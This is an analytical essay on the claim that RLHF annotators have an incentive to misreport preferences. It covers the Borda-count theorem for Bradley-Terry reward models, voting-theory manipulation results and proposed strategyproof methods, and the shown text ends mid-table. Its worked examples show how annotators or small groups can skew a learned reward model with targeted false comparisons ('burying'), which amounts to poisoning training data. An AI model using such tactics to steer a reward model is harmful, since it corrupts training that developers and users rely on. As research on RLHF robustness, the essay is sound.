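# Do annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in RLHF? The argument of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell

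## The paper's claim and the theorem behind it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' outputs. These people, called annotators, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. Annotators disagree with one another, so fitting a single score merges their opinions into one ranking, much as an election does.

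In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks responses as a voting rule called the Borda count would. From this they concluded that annotators, like tactical voters, have an incentive to misreport their preferences in order to sway the learned score.

The ranking result is a theorem with a short proof. The incentive claim is an inference from it, and it needs separate support.

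### From comparisons to scores

The standard fitting method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With s(a) for the score of response a, the formula is

P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

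Training looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), which is close to zero when the winner is well ahead and grows steadily as the winner falls behind. With unlimited data, all that matters about a pair is p(a,b), the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. The quantity to minimise is then the average, over all pairs, of

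−p(a,b) log σ(s(a) − s(b)) − p(b,a) log σ(s(b) − s(a)).

Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a regularisation term, a small penalty of (λ/2) Σ s(a)² on large scores. Without it, the loss may have no minimum, because raising the score of a response that wins every comparison would always lower the loss.

If annotators shared one set of scores and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise, this procedure would recover those scores. People with different tastes do not meet this condition.

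### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not given to the reward model as input, such as the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following. The annotator's identity is the hidden context that matters for misreporting. A reward model usually receives the prompt and the response, but no information about who made the comparison.

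Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell open with the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. When the developer pools everyone's feedback, the reward model learns to give information about the grant a low score, and the chatbot offers less of it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal.

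In the formal model, each annotator z has a utility u(a,z) for each response a and always picks the response with the higher utility. The number p(a,b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, with each tie counted as half. A 60–40 split can therefore come from two groups that are both certain of their opposing preferences. The Bradley-Terry fit treats that split the same way as one produced by identical annotators who each choose response a 60% of the time.

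### Theorem 3.1 and why it holds

The paper defines the Borda count of a response as

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a,b),

where A is the set of responses and |A| their number. It is the average probability that a wins against a response from the set, with a's comparison against itself counting as one half. In an ordinary Borda election each voter ranks the candidates and gives each of them one point for every candidate further down the list. Totalling those points produces the same order, because the two versions differ only in scale and by a constant.

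Theorem 3.1 is that the fitted scores satisfy s(a) > s(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

To see why, consider the scores at the minimum of the loss. Nudging any one of them up or down cannot help, so the derivative with respect to s(a) is zero. With constant factors folded into λ, that condition reads

λ s(a) + Σ_(b≠a) σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_(b≠a) p(a,b).

The sum on the left is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a if a meets every other response once. The sum on the right is the number a actually gets. So, apart from the effect of the regularisation term, training makes the model match each response's total wins, though its predictions for individual pairings may be wrong.

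Adding one half to each side for a's comparison with itself turns the right side into |A| × BC(a) and the left side into G(s(a)), where G(t) = λt + Σ_b σ(t − s(b)). G is the same increasing function for every response, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this by contradiction. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives the direct proof without the regularisation term.

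The mathematics is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted to observed wins back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and they find the theorem in nearly its present form in a 2009 article by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues. The setting was new in 2023, when the theorem was applied to what a reward model does when people disagree.

Borda counts also affect what the chatbot writes, at least in the ideal case. The last stage of RLHF trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses while penalising drift from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The responses with the highest Borda counts therefore gain the most in proportion to their starting probability. If the drift penalty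 is weak, even a small difference in score can change these probabilities a lot, so anyone who can shift the Borda counts can shift what the chatbot writes.

### An example where the learned order overrules a majority

In the Pell Grant case, the learned ranking goes wrong because a majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. Proposition 3.3 shows that the ranking can also go wrong when this doesn't happen, using an example with three responses, a, b and c, and three groups of annotators.

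| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |

Averaged over everyone, the utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. The majorities agree with that order in every pairing: a beats b by 60 to 40, a beats c by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 90 to 10. But the Borda counts are

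- BC(a) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.57
- BC(b) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- BC(c) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.33

and so the reward model puts b first. Response b loses to a, but it beats c by such a margin that its average is higher.

The paper gives only the Borda counts, but the fit is easy to solve. Without regularisation, and with c's score set to 0, a gets about 1.03 and b about 1.17. The fitted model predicts that a beats b 46% of the time and c 74% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. The two errors cancel, so a's total stays at 1.2 wins, but the model ranks b above a, the reverse of their true order.

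Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages, over annotators, the percentile at which each one places a response, so the strength of their preferences doesn't affect it. The 60% whose utility for response *a* is 10 would have the same effect on the count if that utility were 3.1.

Under mild conditions, the learned order does match the order of average utility if each response's departures from its average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (Theorem 3.2). But no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always avoid such reversals (Theorem 3.4). For example, if half the annotators prefer b to a by 3 units and the other half prefer a to b by 1, then b is better on average. If the two numbers are swapped, a is better on average, but the comparisons are still evenly split, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two populations.

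### The conditions, and uneven sampling

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to each response. No real system meets all of these assumptions, and the one about sampling matters more than it may seem.

A modified form of the theorem still holds if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently but draws some responses more often than others. Halpern and colleagues use this form as their main statement. A response's Borda count is then its average win rate against the other responses, weighted by how often each is drawn. In the three-response example, b leads when c makes up a third of the draws, but a overtakes b if c's share falls below a quarter, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

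*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of annotators. Raising a third response's share of the sample from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses the ranking of the other two, and collecting more data does not help. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how the developer samples responses. Whoever chooses which responses to compare therefore has some influence over the ranking, even if every annotator answers sincerely.

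The result does not hold if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, for example because a developer prefers to compare close rivals. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the Borda count is then undefined, and they see no obvious way to extend the equivalence. The proof fails because each response now has its own weighting of opponents, so no single function G works for all of them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain that training still finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This describes the fit precisely, but unlike the Borda count, it is not a long-studied voting rule.

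The assumption of free scores fails in every working reward model, since a neural network cannot change one score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Luise Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response. Such a reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. Halpern and colleagues also note in their survey that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This yields the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule counts how many pairwise majorities a response wins, and in the example above it would put response a first.

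So it seems fair to treat the Borda count as an approximation to what real reward models do, though its accuracy will vary between datasets.

### The incentive claim as written

The incentive claim takes up strikingly little of the paper, given how much has followed from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues write in the abstract that "a key implication" of the theorem is that annotators "have an incentive to misreport their preferences", and that this leads to vulnerabilities when developers deploy RLHF. The abstract of *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, their NeurIPS 2023 workshop version, has the same wording.

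The authors word the claim more cautiously in the body of the paper. In the introduction they write that annotators "may have" such an incentive, and in the list of contributions that the Borda count "can" introduce one. Their support is a single sentence in the section on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. There they call it well known that participants "may have an incentive to misreport" under the Borda count, and cite a 1998 article by Michael Dummett. The paper contains no theorem about misreporting and no worked case of an annotator who gains by it. Its experiments concern hidden context and the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which learns a range of scores for each response. Neither the conclusion nor the appendix on social choice discusses misreporting.

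Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the stronger form of the claim in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*. After explaining the Borda result, he said that annotators "have an incentive to game their preferences" to influence what the model learns, then went straight to the remedy.

Saying that annotators "may have" an incentive to misreport means that some annotator would do better by misreporting in some situations, while "have" suggests that this is normal for people who label data for RLHF. Theorem 3.1 does not establish either claim by itself, because the paper's model does not include misreporting: an annotator's comparisons follow directly from their utilities.

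The theorem supplies one necessary part of the argument. It holds whether or not the comparisons are sincere, so an annotator who switches an answer from b to a raises a's count and lowers b's, and enough such switches change the learned order. The paper relies entirely on the voting literature for whether switching ever gives annotators a result they truly prefer, which depends on the Borda count itself.

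## How misreporting pays under the Borda count

A made-up example shows how an annotator can gain by misreporting. Three annotators judge four responses, a, b, c and d. Two of them rank the responses a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the third ranks them b, a, c, d. Each ranking gives three points to the first response, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last.

| What the third annotator reports | a | b | c | d |
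|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: b, a, c, d | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| A lie: b, c, d, a | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The third annotator's lie lowers a's score by two points, so b wins. The third annotator wanted this result, although two of the three annotators prefer a to b. Voting theorists call this tactic burying, which means ranking a strong rival below options the voter likes less.

RLHF collects comparisons instead of rankings, so here the annotator lies in two comparisons, saying that c and d are each better than a. The annotator answers the other four honestly, including the one between a and b. Because the fitted scores follow the Borda count, the reward model now puts b first. Without regularisation, and with c's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.29 for b, 0.84 for a and −1.48 for d. The model therefore gives b a 61% chance of beating a, even though a wins two thirds of the recorded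 comparisons between them. A developer who rechecked the comparisons between a and b would find nothing wrong, because all of them are honest.

The tactic can also backfire. If the other two annotators bury b in return, by reporting a, c, d, b, then a and c tie for first place with 6 points each, even though all three annotators like c less than either a or b.

### What the lie needs, and how much of it RLHF supplies

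The example relies on four conditions: there are more than two options, the top score decides the outcome, the liar knows which rival is strong, and the liar supplies a third of the data. Whether RLHF meets these conditions must mostly be inferred from how it works.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts RLHF with a textbook election, in which every voter ranks a fixed list of candidates and one candidate wins. In RLHF, the possible responses are endless, each annotator compares a small sample of them, and the result is a function that must also score responses nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig conclude that strategyproofness, the property that no participant can ever gain by misreporting, is "a less pressing concern" when there are very many options and the outcome is a set of scores.

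Misreporting helps the third annotator only because there are more than two responses. If a and b were the only ones, the annotator could lie only about that pair, and the lie would hurt b. Many datasets offer just two responses per prompt, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in their experiments. On any such prompt taken alone, annotators do best by reporting their preferences honestly.

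But a reward model learns from all the prompts together. Suppose a, b and c are kinds of response: cautious, blunt and rambling. An annotator who wants a blunter chatbot could pick a rambling answer over a cautious one to lower the score of cautious answers across all prompts. Generalisation across prompts may therefore supply the missing third option. How strongly it does so depends on the network, and Theorem 3.1 does not cover this case because it assumes that each score can vary independently of the others.

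**An outcome that the top score decides.** A chatbot doesn't always give its highest-scoring response. It gives each response with some probability, so a lie that raises c also makes the chatbot produce c more often, which the liar dislikes. A short calculation shows when the lie is still worth telling. Let π(a) be the probability of response a, u(a) its utility to the annotator, and U the annotator's average utility from the chatbot's responses. At the ideal optimum of RLHF training, raising a response's score slightly changes U in proportion to π(a)(u(a) − U). If a false answer lowers a's score and raises c's by the same small amount, and leaves the other scores alone, it benefits the annotator when

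π(a)(U − u(a)) > π(c)(U − u(c)).

So if a common response is worse than what the annotator gets on average, the annotator can gain by ranking it below a rare one. Suppose the chatbot gives a 50% of the time, b 45% and c 5%, and the annotator values b at 1 and c at 0. If the annotator values a at 0.4, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is about 0.03, so the annotator gains by ranking a below c. If the annotator values a at 0.8, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is about 0.04, so the annotator loses by doing this. Annotators with only a mild preference between the leading responses do better by telling the truth.

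Scores also make lying easier in one respect, because every false answer moves them a little, whereas a lie in an election achieves nothing unless it changes the winner. This makes the second half of Dai and Fleisig's argument less reassuring than it first appears.

To misreport effectively, annotators need to know which responses rival the ones they prefer. They see no running totals, but they do see what the current chatbot writes, and the kinds of response that keep turning up are probably the rivals to rank lower than they honestly would. They may not need to know much more than that. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote tactically with only partial information about the other votes, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and found Borda highly manipulable under these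 conditions.

Computing the best lie is harder in principle. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the problem is NP-hard for two voters working together, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. But their approximate methods found the best manipulation in almost all the random elections they tried, and they concluded that this complexity may be only a weak barrier to manipulation.

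No single annotator supplies a third of a real dataset, but a group can change the winner with a smaller share. The share it needs depends on how close the race is and on how many weaker responses its members can rank above the rival. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a to b, 45% prefer b to a, and everyone prefers both to m weaker responses. If some of those who prefer b rank a last, b overtakes a once their share of all annotators, multiplied by m, exceeds 0.10. That takes a little over 5% of annotators when there are two weaker responses and a little over 1% when there are ten.

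More options therefore give liars more power in this example, contrary to the other half of Dai and Fleisig's argument. The calculation assumes that liars compare a with the weak responses as often as other annotators do. With endless responses, an annotator may rarely see the one they would gain from marking down, and then Dai and Fleisig's point holds. They also cite work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues on binary classification, in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to affect a learned model substantially.

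This argument assumes that annotators care what the chatbot ends up saying. Dai and Fleisig suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems than strategic misreporting. That seems right for people who are paid by the task and will never use the product, but less obviously right for users who rate a chatbot they rely on, like the students in the Pell Grant example.

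### The citation to Dummett

For the incentive to misreport, Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Dummett (1998), *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*. Agenda manipulation means changing the outcome by adding or removing options while everybody votes sincerely. In the classic case, someone who wants y to win introduces a new option z that every voter ranks immediately below y. This can give y the highest Borda count when another option would otherwise have won. Dummett writes that strategic use of this device is "not greatly to be feared", but he thinks it exposes a flaw in the Borda count, which penalises an option for being unlike the others because it treats every step down a ranking as equally large.

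Padding the list of responses is a different problem from misreporting, and whoever draws up the list gains from it. But it can be impossible to tell the two apart from the comparisons alone. In a variant of the example with three annotators, the list at first holds only a and b, and a wins by two to one. Someone then adds c and d, two slightly worse versions of b. All three annotators report honestly. The first two rank the four responses a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. These are the same reports as in the lie above, and b again wins by 7 points to 6.

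Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, proves a general version, in which one group of voters ranks candidate a first and then k similar rivals in a fixed order, while a second group ranks the k rivals in the same order but above a. Under Borda, a wins only if the first group is more than k times as large as the second. John Q (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, is much more worried than Dummett and argues that manipulation would make Borda "completely unworkable" if anybody were free to stand. Annotators in RLHF don't usually write the responses they compare, so the power to add candidates belongs mainly to the developer.

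Dummett wrote about misreporting elsewhere. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, quotes a 1961 article by Dummett and Robin Farquharson, who thought that insincere voting would probably be advantageous at times under any voting procedure. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, and Dummett published his own proof in his 1984 book *Voting Procedures*. Any of these works would have supported the paper's sentence better.

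The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from the strict rankings of two or more voters, when there are at least three options and each can win under some combination of rankings. Any such rule either is a dictatorship, in which one voter's first choice always wins, or sometimes lets a voter get a result they truly prefer by reporting a false ranking. Borda with a fixed tie-breaking rule is not a dictatorship, so some voter can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and it does not apply directly to a reward model, which produces scores rather than a winner.

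### How often the opportunity arises

People's preferences might happen to follow a pattern in which lying never helps. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi looked for sets of rankings with this property. If every option must come first in at least one ranking, and Borda must resist manipulation under every tie-breaking rule, the only sets that qualify consist of one ranking and its rotations. For four options, an example is abcd, dabc, cdab and bcda, which is 4 of the 24 possible rankings. In this set, everyone who prefers a to b places a exactly one step higher, so a voter limited to these rankings can't widen the gap by lying. Opinions about chatbot responses seem unlikely to be so regular, and annotators could still give answers outside the pattern.

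Green-Armytage estimated how often manipulation is possible with realistic preferences. One source of these preferences was the American National Election Studies, whose surveys between 1968 and 2008 asked respondents to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage turned these ratings into thousands of imaginary elections and checked whether some group of voters could get a winner they all preferred by voting insincerely. The table gives the share of elections in which this was possible. Plurality counts first choices only. Minimax, also called maximin, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Hare, also called instant runoff, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.

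| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 55.3% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| Plurality | 28.9% | 50.5% | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| Minimax | 28.0% | 41.3% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| Hare | 3.1% | 7.9% | 13.2% | 22.1% |

Burying alone was enough to manipulate 43% of the four-candidate elections under Borda. In 99% of the Borda elections that a group could manipulate, the manipulation worked if everyone who preferred the challenger simply ranked the challenger first and the sincere winner last.

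These figures describe what a bloc of any size could do if it knew how everyone else was voting. A lone annotator is in a weaker position. Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* compares how vulnerable rules that award points by place in the ranking are to small groups. Borda was the least susceptible of these rules with three candidates, and it still did fairly well with more. Its bad reputation therefore comes largely from what big groups can do, and in RLHF an organised campaign would be a more serious worry than scattered individual liars.

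### Whether misreporting makes the result worse

Misreporting can improve the outcome of a Borda count. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters who had only noisy information about one another's preferences. Each voter misreported when the expected gain exceeded the expected loss by a set margin. In nearly all the settings, the candidate with the highest total utility won more often with strategic voting than with sincere voting.

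Lying can improve results because it lets voters express how strongly they feel, which a sincere ranking does not. Voters who can barely tolerate their second choice are the most likely to bury it, so widely disliked candidates lose more points than widely liked ones. Burying alone improved results only when strength of feeling was strongly linked to how voters ranked the candidates. Lehtinen's other tactic, moving an acceptable second choice to the top to keep out the worst candidate, helped whether or not that link was strong.

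The three-response example from Proposition 3.3 shows both the benefit and the danger of misreporting. In it, 60% of annotators value a at 10 and b at 3, but b has the highest Borda count. If a little over a sixth of that majority rank b below c, a wins, and the average utility of the winning response rises from 2.8 to 6. If the whole majority does so, a still wins, but the 30% who favour b can then retaliate by ranking c first. This makes c the winner, although it has the lowest average utility of the three.

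Lehtinen's finding also depends on the measure of success. Strategic voting made Borda less likely to elect the candidate who beats every other one head to head. Lehtinen argues that total utility is the better standard, because people's votes in the model depend on how much they care. Even on that standard, the result is about voters choosing for themselves, so it gives little reassurance if a small group of annotators distorts a chatbot that millions of other people use.

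### Changing the voting rule

A developer might want to replace Borda if it is so easy to manipulate. In an appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that knows only the share of annotators who prefer each response in each pair. They prove that, among rules that award points by place in the ranking, such a system could apply only Borda and rescaled versions of it.

A system that receives only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair cannot count first choices. A case with two annotators, adapted from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's proof, shows why. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses b, a, c and the other ranks them c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly. The same is true if the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. The shares are therefore identical in both cases, but the first choices are b and c in the first case and a and c in the second.

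The Copeland rule and maximin can still be used, because both work from head-to-head results. (The paper's formula for maximin uses only the winner of each pairing, while the usual version uses the size of the vote, which the pairwise shares also provide.) In the four-response example, either rule would choose a despite the third annotator's false answers, since a still beats every other response by two to one.

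Other lies would still succeed. In an example from Green-Armytage, 49% of voters rank three candidates a > b > c, 24% rank them b > a > c, 24% b > c > a, and 3% c > b > a. Candidate b beats both of the others head to head and wins under maximin. If the 49% bury b by voting a > c > b, then c beats b by 52 to 48. Every candidate has then lost once, and a wins under maximin because its defeat, by 51 to 49, is the narrowest. Under Copeland, the same lie produces a three-way tie, which a would win if the tie-breaking rule favoured it.

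The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that any rule of this kind that picks a single winner will sometimes give people an incentive to misreport. Changing the rule can still make these opportunities rarer. In the survey data with four candidates, the rate was 78% under Borda, 41% under maximin and 8% under Hare. But Hare requires people's first choices, which pairwise shares don't determine. In the two cases above with identical pairwise shares, Hare would eliminate a first in one and b first in the other. A developer who wanted to use it would have to collect rankings of several responses from each annotator.

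## Later theory on truthful reporting and its cost

If every reasonable rule for picking a single winner sometimes rewards misreporting, a developer could keep the rule and charge annotators for their influence on the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this. In its model, each annotator reports a probability for each response to show how much they favour it, and wants the pooled probabilities to be close to their own.

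In their example, one annotator favours the first of two responses by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. The pooling rule takes the lowest figure that anyone gives each response, then rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, the first response gets 33%. If the lone annotator claims to favour it by 87% to 13%, the first response gets the 60% the annotator wanted.

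Park and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport with a charge adapted from auction theory. Each annotator pays the amount by which their report makes the result worse for the others. Reporting honestly is then always an annotator's best choice, and the pooled result is the best one for the group as a whole. Park and colleagues admit that most RLHF systems have no such charge, but suggest that a government could levy it as a tax or that an AI company could build it into annotators' pay. The company would also need to know how much money a given change in the result is worth to each annotator, which seems hard to find out.

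### How much damage one annotator can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think payments are often impractical and look for a learning method that makes honesty worthwhile without them. Their model, unlike the Borda paper's, includes annotators who can choose to misreport and who care how the trained model behaves.

Each of k annotators labels n comparisons that the developer has chosen. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of features known to the developer, and the weights differ between annotators. Honest annotators label according to their true weights, with Bradley-Terry noise, and dishonest ones label as a person with different weights would. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect a higher true reward from the trained model by using false weights, whatever labels the others submit.

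Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two RLHF methods are manipulable, and cite the Borda argument as motivation. Both methods estimate each annotator's reward separately, whereas the Borda argument describes a single reward model fitted to all annotators' pooled data. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' total reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

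Their counterexample to Pessimistic Social Welfare has two annotators and two features. The first annotator cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, while response b has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. With honest labels, a wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first annotator gets 0.5. If this annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, a's apparent total falls to 0.5, so b wins and the first annotator gets 0.75. Almost the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

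A single liar can also do far more damage than this. To put numbers on the construction, suppose ten annotators each give feature 1 a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives feature 2 a weight of 1, the largest allowed. Response a has almost a full unit of feature 1. Response b has 0.01 of feature 2 and almost a full unit of feature 3, which nobody cares about. If everyone labels honestly, a is worth nearly 1 in total and b is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh annotator claims to care only about feature 3, b appears very slightly better than a, and the model learns to produce b. The liar gains 0.01, while the total value to the other ten falls from nearly 1 to 0.

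This resembles burying: the eleventh annotator lies about a feature that affects nobody's reward, so the lie costs its author nothing.

The example works only if the ten honest annotators have weak preferences. Their weights add up to 1, the most that one annotator may report. If each gave feature 1 the full weight of 1, a's total would be nearly 10 and a single lie could not overturn it. The result is therefore alarming for small panels or mild preferences, but less so for thousands of annotators with firm views.

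### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that any strategyproof method performs poorly in the worst case. With k annotators, there are preferences for which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, which is 1% for 100 annotators.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem must either be a dictatorship or allow at most two candidates ever to win.

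A dictatorship does badly if everyone else ranks the dictator's first choice last and the dictator's second choice first. It then achieves a total of about 1, when about k was available. A rule restricted to two candidates does badly when nobody likes either of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and two-candidate rules. Suppose every annotator has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. A randomly chosen dictator picks their own favourite, which pleases one person, so the compromise that would have pleased everyone hardly ever wins.

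These are extreme cases, and the bound does not measure how much a strategyproof method loses on ordinary preferences. It also allows any pattern of preferences over any set of responses, so a method may do better if the problem has more structure.

### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose such a method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's recorded comparisons most probable. The method has five steps:

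1. Compute the MLE for each annotator from that annotator's comparisons alone.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the weights the annotator was using.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible pick to get a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could respond, by its expected reward under the least favourable candidate median.
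5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The median protects against exaggeration. Suppose three annotators give a feature weights of −1, −0.5 and 1. The average is about −0.17, so a method that averaged the weights would avoid the feature. If the third annotator claimed a weight of 2, the average would rise to about 0.17 and the method would seek it out. The median is −0.5 in both cases.

For this to work, the model must be able to raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve must form a box. Annotators then in effect vote on each feature separately, choosing between more and less of it, and lying never helps in a vote between two options. The assumption also rules out the cases behind the 1/k bound, where giving more of one response means giving less of another. But it's demanding for chatbots, since a response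 can't be both very short and very thorough.

The method would be fully strategyproof with the exact reported weights. But it must estimate them, and an estimate may have the wrong sign by chance, so an annotator can gain a little by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies poorly. Such exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee on total reward, because it leaves the signs of the weights correct.

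That guarantee limits the shortfall in average reward to a term proportional to √(d/k) plus another proportional to k√(d/n). As the number of annotators, k, increases, the first term shrinks but the second grows. If k doubles, each annotator has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term unchanged.

The first term also relies on a lemma that the median of annotators' weights approaches their average as the number of annotators grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many annotators there are. The method would then avoid a feature that is good on average, much as the pooled reward model does in the Pell Grant example.

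### When ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule under three conditions. Each annotator's utility must be a weighted sum of the features that the reward model uses, annotators must always choose the response they prefer, and the trained model must face the same mix of questions as the annotators did. This result seems to contradict the Borda argument.

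A question here is a choice between two responses. The trained model doesn't always choose the one with the higher score, but chooses each with its Bradley-Terry probability. Let α be the difference in features between the two responses, θ the fitted weights and μ the share of labels that favour the first response. At the end of training, the average over all questions of

(σ(α·θ) − μ) α

is zero. This is a more general form of the condition behind Theorem 3.1. It matches totals for each feature instead of each response's wins, and the two conditions are the same when every response has a feature of its own.

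Annotators' utilities are weighted sums of the same features, so matching the feature totals also matches each annotator's total utility. Every annotator therefore does exactly as well, on average, as under a lottery that answers each question with the answer of one of its annotators, drawn at random. In the lottery, a false label matters only if the annotator who gave it is drawn, and then the question gets the answer that annotator likes less, so no annotator can gain by lying.

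In the real model, a false label shifts the shared weights and changes the answers to many questions. But the annotator's gains and losses from these changes add up to the same loss as in the lottery.

Wojtowicz and colleagues place pooled RLHF in a family of rules called voting by issues, in which each question is settled separately and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. They prove that every rule in this family is strategyproof. If each annotator also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn annotator decides everything. A single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery or approximate it arbitrarily closely.

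The theorem holds only for noiseless labels because annotators can exaggerate when labels are noisy. Suppose an honest annotator who mildly prefers a to b picks a only 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this annotator gains by labelling as if the preference were stronger, and that more exaggeration is always better. In the limit, the annotator picks a every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues would count this as misreporting, because they define honesty as labelling with the natural amount of noise. It's a mild form of misreporting, since the annotator never claims to prefer the worse response.

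### Why the Borda argument can still hold

The lottery result and the Borda argument concern the same fitted scores but rest on different assumptions about how they are used. The four-response example shows how much the use matters. Suppose the third annotator values b at 10, a at 2, c at 1 and d at 0, and considers telling the same lie as before, that c and d are both better than a. The table gives this annotator's average utility from the trained model, assuming the annotators compared every pair equally often and there is no regularisation.

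| What the trained model does | Third annotator honest | Third annotator lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, all pairs equally common | 4.9 | 4.8 |
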